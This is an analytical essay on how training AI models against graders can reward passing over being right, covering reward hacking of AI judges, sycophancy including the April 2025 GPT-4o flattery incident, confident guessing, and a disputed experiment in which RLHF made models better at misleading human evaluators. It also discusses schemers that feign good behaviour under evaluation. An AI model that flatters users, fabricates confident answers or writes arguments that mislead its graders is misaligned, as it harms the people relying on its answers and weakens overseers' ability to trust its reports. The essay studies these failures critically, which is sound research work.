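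The same thing can happen at the pension fund. Suppose the fund gives a document model new files, and the analyst whose verdicts trained the model grades its conclusions. The model might have memorised the old files, it might predict what the analyst will conclude, or it might understand the files. The table below gives invented but reasonable chances of passing in each case, with a second column for grading by an outside expert who spends a week on each file and has none of the analyst's habits.

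| What the model does | Passes new files graded by the analyst | Passes new files graded by the outside expert |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised the old files | 5% | 5% |
| Predicts the analyst | 90% | 20% |
| Understands the files | 90% | 90% |

If the fund begins by thinking the three explanations equally likely, a pass from the analyst on the new files cuts the chance of memorising from 33% to about 3% and raises each of the others to 49%. Because the other two remain equally likely, the pass doesn't help the fund tell whether the model understands toll roads or predicts the analyst. A pass from the outside expert would give 78% for understanding and 17% for predicting the analyst.

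In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separates new items from new graders. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer medical questions. An inexpensive AI judge, GPT-4o mini, scored its answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 training steps, they also tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 questions with criteria written by physicians. The training judge graded these answers, and so did a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training.

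Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising, eventually to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A developer who tested the model on new questions with new criteria, but used the training judge, would have seen steady improvement.

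Yang and colleagues point out that the stronger judge can also be wrong, so they don't interpret the size of the gap. Their evidence is that the two scores moved in opposite directions. If the stronger judge always scored answers too low by the same amount, its scores wouldn't fall while the answers improved. A judge whose mistakes changed with the model's style could produce that pattern, and the experiment can't fully rule this out. They also found that the model's answers became more uniform and template-like late in training, which fits their view that it had learned to produce what the first judge scored highly.

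The early part of the run is more favorable to the realist. For the first 240 steps, the model improved by the other judge's scores as well as the training judge's. The researchers also made the grader less predictable by leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step, which reduced the fall in the science experiment from 21.5 points to 16.4.

### How independent a second grader is

Choosing a better grader from the start, based on its accuracy on a held-out check, may not avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges of several sizes to imitate a larger reference judge's preferences between short stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. On held-out stories, the judges that reasoned agreed with the reference judge more often at every size. The researchers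 then used the judges to train story-writing models and had the reference judge rate the results. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained by the less accurate judges received higher ratings.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of human stories evidently doesn't determine how it will handle stories that a model writes to score well with it. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. The reference judge was hardly independent, since it had supplied the labels from which the other judges learned. Raychev and colleagues tried a different judge in a smaller follow-up, but the results were inconclusive.

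A second reviewer is most informative when it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Suppose, as before, that a quarter of models are accurate, that an accurate model passes a second review 90% of the time, and that every model under review has already learned to satisfy the fund's analyst. If the second reviewer doesn't know the analyst's methods and passes only 20% of the inaccurate models, a pass raises the probability of accuracy from 25% to 60%. If the second reviewer learned the job from the analyst and passes 70% of the inaccurate models, a pass raises it only to 30%. Two AI judges trained on much the same text, or two people from the same office, may share many of their mistakes, which would put them closer to the second case.

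An independent grader may also be looking for something else. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed code that AI agents had written to fix faults in those projects. All the code had passed SWE-bench's automated tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. The tests were therefore a poor guide to whether the maintainers would accept the code. This doesn't mean that half of the fixes were wrong, since maintainers can reject code that works, for instance because it is hard to read. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR notes that, unlike human programmers, they had no opportunity to respond to criticism.

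*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) advises researchers to say what their independent evaluation measures instead of assuming it is always right. When two graders disagree, either at least one of them is missing something or they apply different criteria, and someone has to look at the cases to find out which.

### What held-out checks show about claims nobody can check

Many claims go unchecked only because checking them is expensive, and the fund can use ordinary sampling for these. Suppose a model has produced 1,000 conclusions about toll roads. The fund picks 50 at random and pays the outside expert to check them, and all 50 are right. If more than about 6% of the 1,000 were wrong, a sample with no errors would occur less than one time in twenty. The fund can then reasonably trust most of the other 950, whether the model accommodated them, predicted them or did some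 of each.

The fund can use this to estimate how often the model is wrong, but not where. Suppose the analyst would have overlooked a withdrawn forecast in ten of the 1,000 files, and the model has learned to overlook it too. A random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none of those ten. The model is still right 99% of the time, which may be good enough if the fund has a small stake in every road, but is much less reassuring if most of its money is in one of the ten roads affected. To find out whether the model copies the analyst's mistakes, the expert should look for files that the analyst would get wrong and test the model on those.

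The philosopher Mario Alai places a similar condition on evidence for realism. He thinks a successful prediction counts most when it was improbable beforehand and differs in kind from the data that went into the theory. Another toll road from the same region is a new item, but not a very different one. A file with a type of fault that no earlier grader could detect is a better test.

Events will eventually show whether some conclusions were right. If the model says in 2026 that a road's tolls will cover its debt until 2036, the fund can wait and see whether they do. Analysts' habits don't affect how many cars use the road, so this check is about as independent as a check can be, much like the laboratory measurements that tested AlphaFold 2. But it is slow, and a single road proves little, because a sound forecast can fail in a recession and a careless one can come true.

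No one will ever grade some of the model's other conclusions, such as a claim it might make that a road would have paid its debt if the government hadn't built a free motorway beside it. Held-out checks on other claims can still give the fund some reason to believe this, because they rule out many of the ways a model could be right about everything else and wrong here. In the example with three kinds of model, new files graded by the same analyst raised the chance that the model understood the files from 33% to 49%.

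Even a perfect record on new checks couldn't distinguish a model that understands the files from one that simulates the best grader the fund could ever hire, because the simulator would also pass every check that anyone could carry out. To tell them apart, the fund would need another kind of evidence, such as knowledge of which one its training method tends to produce.

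## Sycophancy and confident guessing: failures that need no deception

Two well-studied failures of language models suggest what training on grades tends to produce. Sycophancy is giving answers that people agree with or like to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Confident guessing is answering questions the model can't answer reliably in the same tone as those it can.

Selecting a model for passing checks can produce one that passes without being right, even if it has no hidden aim and no idea that it is wrong. Much of the worry about trusting AI systems concerns scheming, in which a model knowingly behaves well under evaluation to pursue a hidden aim. But even someone who finds scheming far-fetched has reason to be cautious about trusting a model with a good record.

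### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compares training a model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a huge company the child has inherited. Some applicants are saints, who want to help. Others are sycophants, who want to please the child and will follow instructions to the letter, regardless of the effect on the company. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. In the version in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the sycophants make sure the business looks healthy to the owner.

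Saints, sycophants and schemers all do well at the interview. A saint gives good answers to help, a sycophant to please the child, and a schemer to get the job. If each type is equally likely to pass, the child learns nothing about an applicant's type from a pass. Harder questions would help only if the child could tell good answers from bad ones.

Training can produce a sycophant more easily than a schemer, because a schemer needs a goal that extends beyond training and some idea of when people are evaluating it. A model can become sycophantic just because, on some training questions, pleasing the grader earned better grades than being right. Suppose an analyst at the pension fund writes, "I think the tolls will cover the debt. Does the file support that?" The analyst's opinion is in the question, so a model can please the analyst without simulating how analysts read files.

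Cotra's sycophants are people with a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that "sycophancy" traditionally meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which presupposes a human agent. But researchers who measure sycophancy in models usually measure only behaviour, such as how far an answer moves toward the user's view. A selection explanation of that behaviour works whether or not the model contains a better answer that it fails to give.

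### How agreement earns a higher grade

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that raters sometimes choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that is correct, the reward model learns this preference, and training amplifies it. This can happen even if nobody wants a sycophantic model and the raters prefer the truth on most questions.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants were more positive about an argument if the user claimed to like it, and more negative if the user claimed to dislike it. When users challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Sycophantic errors don't always come from ignorance, since an assistant discussed a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's when a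 user credited it to her, although it could name Donne as the author when asked directly.

The team then examined which features of answers human raters had preferred. GPT-4 assessed 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability that raters would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points.

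Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in a model. If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, six points above an even split, the reward model's formula scores it about 0.24 higher than the other answer. With *β* at 0.1, the odds formula for training then multiplies the odds of agreement by about 11.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the endorsements were well written and the bare corrections gave no details, so the higher scores may partly reflect fuller answers. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher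 than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

The evidence was weakest for the last step, in which training amplifies the preference. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this reward model, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes became more common. But when the researchers took up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, this repetition and agreement with wrong suggestions both became less common, even though the reward model sometimes favours agreement.

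### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. Consider a question in which the user states a false belief, and let *a* be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. Let *A* be the average of exp(*r*/*β*) over the endorsing answers and *C* the average over the correcting ones, where *r* is the reward and *β* the price of moving away from the starting model. If training reaches its ideal end point, the share of endorsing answers changes by

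*a*(1 − *a*)(*A* − *C*) / (*aA* + (1 − *a*)*C*)

Every factor in this expression is positive except possibly *A* − *C*, so training increases sycophancy on the question if *A* is larger than *C* and reduces it if *A* is smaller. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so training changes its answers little in that case. The largest changes tend to come on questions where the starting model gave both kinds of answer about equally often, which are often the ones people most want help with.

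When training is weak, comparing the average rewards is enough to predict which kind of answer will become more common. Stronger training gives more weight to the best-scoring answers, which can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten endorsements score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 2. Corrections have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.2. If the model starts by endorsing the false belief 20% of the time, weak training, with *β* at 2, lowers this to about 19%. Strong training, with *β* at 0.5, raises it to 37%, because the charming endorsements become much more common. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or only the early part of training, would expect sycophancy to fall.

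Something similar happens when the reward model learns from raters. Suppose raters choose the endorsement over the correction 60% of the time in nine of every ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the endorsement is absurd. The reward model will give corrections the higher average score, because it uses a log-odds scale, on which the one strong preference for correction outweighs the nine weak preferences for endorsement. The result depends on how strongly raters prefer agreement, as well as how often.

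To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took questions containing a user's mistake and generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where endorsements scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the others. This dependence on the question helps explain the mixed results for Claude 2.

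Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks a question also grades the answer. Independent raters might prefer a supportive answer out of politeness, but the person who asked may hold the mistaken belief it supports. The researchers did not test this, but OpenAI had already done something like it on a very large scale.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

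On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them.

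OpenAI had combined several changes involving memory, fresher data and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

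The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked with the model before release thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

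The A/B test was bound to be a poor check on this fault. OpenAI measures the results of such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it had just trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test therefore used new conversations with largely the same grader, as when the pension fund gives its model new files and has the old analyst mark them. The expert testers, who did notice something, were closer to an independent grader.

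By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

The episode fits the selection explanation well, including the conjecture about people who grade answers to their own questions. It is weaker as proof because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the new reward.

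### Imitation, instructions or selection

Sycophancy could have other causes. Models learn first from human writing, in which people often agree with each other, defer to experts and apologise when someone objects. A model might be sycophantic because it imitates them. Developers also instruct models to be supportive, and a model might be taking those instructions too far.

If imitation is the cause, sycophancy should appear before anyone trains the model on grades. Earlier studies disagreed on this. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before RLHF, and that RLHF made little difference. A year later, the researcher known as nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI models that had only been pretrained and found almost no sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning.

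In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of models from five open families, before and after different training stages. In one test, they added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. They measured the model's lead, which is how strongly it favoured its own answer over B without the sentence, and the push, which is how much the sentence reduced that lead. Both are differences in log-odds, so a push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5.

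The models were open to such pushes before any later training. They sensibly gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong, but even the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's opinion. Later training mostly kept the ranking of sources by influence, but it made the models' preferred answers lead the alternatives by two to twenty times as much. The models therefore changed their answers less often, even when the push was no smaller. A developer who counted only changed answers would conclude that training had made the models less sycophantic, when it had mainly made them more certain, including of their mistakes.

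In the other test, the model answered first and the user then objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." With few exceptions, the models without later training gave up at most a fifth of their correct answers, and hardly any of those they were most sure of. The finished versions gave up more than half of the correct answers they were unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of the fifth they were most sure of. When the user proposed another answer instead, several of the finished models switched to it almost regardless of how sure they had been. A model that treated the objection as evidence should have resisted more when it was surer of its answer, and Yao and colleagues call the behavior they found compliance.

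So imitation can explain much of the deference to a claim in the question, but not why the models give way to objections. Instructions can't explain that either, because these models received no system prompt. The GPT-4o episode shows only that instructions can make sycophancy milder.

Training on grades isn't the only possible cause, because the later training begins with imitating example answers. In the Tülu 3 family, giving way to the user was most common after that first stage and became less common after training on preferences. In OLMo 2, it increased at every stage. Perhaps the example answers contained too many apologies. Someone selected those examples, but the model learned from them by imitation.

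Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, give another reason to doubt that sycophancy has a single cause. They studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier could identify the kind from the resulting text only 57.8% of the time, but from the fourteenth layer onward, the model's internal activity separated the three kinds completely. Two models that flatter in the same words may therefore need different remedies.

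Sharma and colleagues isolated the effect of grading by changing only the grader. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used different graders to select the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal grader that always ranked truthful answers above sycophantic ones did so about 25% of the time, presumably where the model had written no truthful answer. Since the candidates were the same, the difference is due to the grader.

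That experiment and the one by Shapira and colleagues on choosing among answers used filtering, so they are only indirect evidence of training's effect. The experiment by Harris and colleagues with one-digit sums is more direct, because they trained their models on the flawed grades. The evidence suggests that models learn much of this behavior by imitation, and that the grader helps determine whether training increases or reduces it.

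It is less clear how common sycophancy is in the newest commercial models. Yao and colleagues mostly studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2024, that answered with a single letter without reasoning first. Users have given their impressions of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds it "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. If so, the model is pleasing the grader rather than the user, but the mechanism would be much the same.

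The pension fund can partly protect itself, without knowing the cause, by having the analyst keep opinions private from the model. Suppose the analyst is right about 70% of roads. If the analyst states an opinion, the model might agree 95% of the time when the opinion is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then has a Bayes factor of about 1.6 and raises the probability that the analyst is right to 79%. If the analyst keeps the opinion private, the model might reach the same conclusion 85% of the time when the opinion is right and 25% of the time when it is wrong. The Bayes factor is then 3.4, and the probability rises to 89%.

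### Why guessing scores better than silence

Sycophancy depends on a grader that sometimes prefers the wrong answer, but even a grader that never accepts a wrong answer can train a model to give more wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under this scoring, even a wild guess is better than a blank because it has some chance of earning a point.

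Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One admits what it doesn't know and scores 60. The other guesses and scores about 68, but makes about 32 false statements. A developer who chooses between them by score will choose the one that guesses. Training on such scores also directly encourages guessing, as long as guesses sometimes succeed.

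Confident guessing doesn't require deception. The grader marks every answer correctly, and the model needn't believe that its guess is false. The fault is that the score gives a false statement and an admission of ignorance the same mark, even though a false statement is worse for someone who will act on the answer. If a page of the toll-road file is missing, the pension fund would much rather be told that the model can't find the interest rate than be given a plausible guess.

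Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but an honest admission might still score below a fair answer containing invented facts. They argue that adding a few tests for false statements won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence level *t*, tell the model what it is, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score from answering is

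*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above that level of confidence. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print it as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
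| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With this penalty, the model that answers "I don't know" still scores 60 on the hundred questions, while the one that guesses falls to 60 + 8 − 96 = −28. The penalty reverses their ranking, although neither model has changed.

The scheme works only if the model can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right. A model that is 95% confident of a falsehood will still state it. The developer also has to choose *t*. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the harm an error does, but they think this is impractical because the harm varies so much between users. They therefore suggest stating *t* in each question, so that one model can serve both users who want its best guess and users who want only near-certainties.

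### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this tendency with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. It calls this share the hallucination rate.

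The rates vary widely between models of similar ability. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, the firm had measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both had rates of 4%.

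A model can have a low rate without knowing much. The small model LFM3-1.7B comes next, at 8%, and a model could reach 0% by declining every question. A high rate doesn't always mean reckless guessing. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrong, which is roughly 57% of the 21% it failed to get right.

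A well-calibrated model could produce those figures. Suppose it is certain of 61 answers out of 100, 60% sure of another 30, and ignorant of the last 9. If it answers all but the last 9, it will get 79 right (61 + 18) and 12 wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test with a score of one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong answer, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. Under that rule, the model was right to answer the 30 questions it was 60% sure of. With *t* at 0.75, it should have left them blank, and its hallucination rate would have been zero. The rate also excludes correct guesses, so it doesn't measure how often a model guesses overall.

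Wrong answers can come from sources other than guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models repeat common human misconceptions, which they may state with high confidence. Kalai and colleagues trace the original errors to imitation in the first stage of training, before any grading, and argue that the scoring of later tests helps to preserve them. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model fresh from the first stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

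The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under the usual grading, but not how much of the guessing in today's models is due to that grading. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same questions and penalize wrong answers in only one of them. Kalai and colleagues did not do this. Some indirect evidence suggests that much of the guessing is avoidable. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave false answers to 51% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. (The firm changed the questions in October, so these figures aren't comparable with later ones.) OpenAI may have changed the grading, the training data or something else to get this result.

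## Whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing: a disputed experiment

A careful reader can still catch the wrong answers that sycophancy and guessing produce. Training would do more damage if it also made wrong answers harder to catch, because people's approval would become weaker evidence of accuracy just as developers came to rely on it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in an experiment with human evaluators, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Other researchers later examined the code and found that, on one of the two tasks, the set-up had left the model little to learn besides how to make wrong answers harder to catch.

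### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time judges it, and the automatic grade it receives as a training reward. The automatic grade stands in for the person's verdict because human verdicts are too expensive to collect at every training step. The researchers suspected that a model trained on the automatic grade would learn to exploit its weaknesses, and that people would share those weaknesses.

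In the reading task, the model answers a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. It chooses between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and writes an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and the program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

The researchers ran the reading experiment twice, with different reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other was more general and imitated the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This was close to how people checked programs, since evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests for each one. The two-test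 grade correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

The researchers trained two models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters, first on example answers and then on the automatic grades. People judged each model's answers from before and after the second step, without knowing which were which.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

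### Where the extra approval went

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
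| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

An evaluator errs by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. If the share of right answers stays the same, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted rises by half the sum of the increases in the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate. For the programs, this is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14.3 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. On the reading task with the general reward model, wrong answers accounted for about 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

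The 58.5% error rate is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, so some of the errors came from people who were only unsure about a right answer.

The evaluators kept up their effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading questions from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes when judging the trained version's programs. The time limit may have mattered, because readers who used all their time would probably have caught more errors with a longer limit. The researchers didn't vary the limit.

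Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The arguments were more consistent after training. Programs became harder to read after training, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3%. The evaluator found the mistake in the earlier program but accepted the later one because it passed every test the evaluator had written.

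To find out whether the flawed grade was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness itself, and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the automatic grades. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and evaluators often said they weren't sure. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't make models misleading under every reward.

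### What the model and its grader could see

As they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment and ended up investigating it. They reran the reading task with the general reward model and found the original pattern in the automatic scores, where reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model supplied with the code already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

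The reason was in the code. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but never the story, so it could judge only whether the argument sounded good, not whether it was true. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of the story. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, it judged that the cut version lacked the information needed to answer in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

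In the reading experiment, the model usually had no way of working out the right answer, and its grader could not detect a wrong one. This changes the meaning of the result, which had seemed to show the model becoming more convincing instead of more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. This required replacing Llama 2, which couldn't read such long inputs, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%. (Their appendix describes a rise from 36% to 70%, so the size of the gain is somewhat uncertain.)

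Since they had changed several things at once, they also ran a version that kept the new model and instructions but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story was necessary for most of the improvement. But they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the reward rose. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the lack of the full story. Their own test contradicts this, because the reward hacking disappeared while the story was still missing, so the new model or the new instructions must have helped.

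The test also weakens the original claim less than it seems to. Wen and colleagues were mainly concerned with approval rising while correctness stayed the same. In the version without the full story, the reward apparently still rose while accuracy stayed near 50%, although nobody checked whether people would also have approved of the answers more.

### Whether the missing text was a mistake

Wen and colleagues defended the design. They said that they had made the reward model flawed on purpose, to study weak supervision, and that they had never prompted or trained the model to deceive anyone. They didn't show the reward model the story, they said, because a person in a hurry can't check every answer against a long text. They also said that common training software cuts long inputs too, and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise.

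Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper doesn't mention these choices. A table in its appendix does omit the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model in training, which did receive part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out the design from it. Some of the earlier studies that inspired the design also kept the story from the judges, but they gave the judges other help, such as software that verified quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer.

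The critics are right to dispute the paper's claim that it studies "a standard RLHF pipeline", because a developer who discovered that a model couldn't see the text it was answering questions about would fix the problem. The defence of the reward model is stronger, and the paper's own results support it. Even before the training on grades, evaluators who had the passage and three minutes to consult it misjudged more than 40% of the reading answers, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. A grader who has the text but too little time to read it may therefore not be much better than one without it.

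### What the re-examination leaves open

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three experiments. They expect the same fault affected the other reading experiment, whose reward model also wasn't given the story, but they didn't rerun it. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result, so it remains fairly good evidence for the original claim.

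They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The original evaluators had the passages, and they accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. The missing text helps explain why the model learned to write such arguments, but it doesn't make the arguments less convincing.

Greater accuracy also doesn't show that the remaining wrong answers are easy to catch. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the repaired experiment, while people's acceptance of wrong answers rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original one. Wrong answers that people accept would then fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%. People would be misled less often overall, but they would be more likely to accept a wrong answer when shown one. Only a new study with human evaluators could show whether this happens.

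### What each version of the experiment selected

The original reading experiment is a nearly pure case of selection for passing. The reward model couldn't distinguish true arguments from false ones, so right and wrong answers earned about the same reward on average. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, as the odds formula for training predicts when rewards are equal. But the reward model gave fluent arguments more reward than clumsy ones, so training made fluent arguments more common. Selection explains all of the model's improvement without reference to truth.

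Selection also explains why the model's answers improved in the repaired experiment, but there it selected partly for correctness. The grader could check the argument against the story, and the model could find the answer there. An anti-realist about trained models therefore can't conclude that a model's success is unrelated to accuracy just because selection produced it. But the repaired result depends on a grader that reads the whole text, so a realist can't treat it as typical.

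In the original experiment, neither the model nor its grader could reach the facts, and in the repaired version both could. Neither experiment tests the case that matters most to the pension fund, where the document model can read the whole toll-road file but the analyst who grades it has only an afternoon. Developers rarely need to cut a story down to 480 tokens any more, but their graders still have limited time. As models take on longer tasks, the gap between what a model can read and what its grader can check is likely to grow.

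### When the model knows something the user does not

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a model in that position. Their chatbot advised shoppers and could see a table of product features that the shoppers couldn't. The researchers trained one version on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had learned whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. Another language model played the shopper and supplied both sets of ratings.

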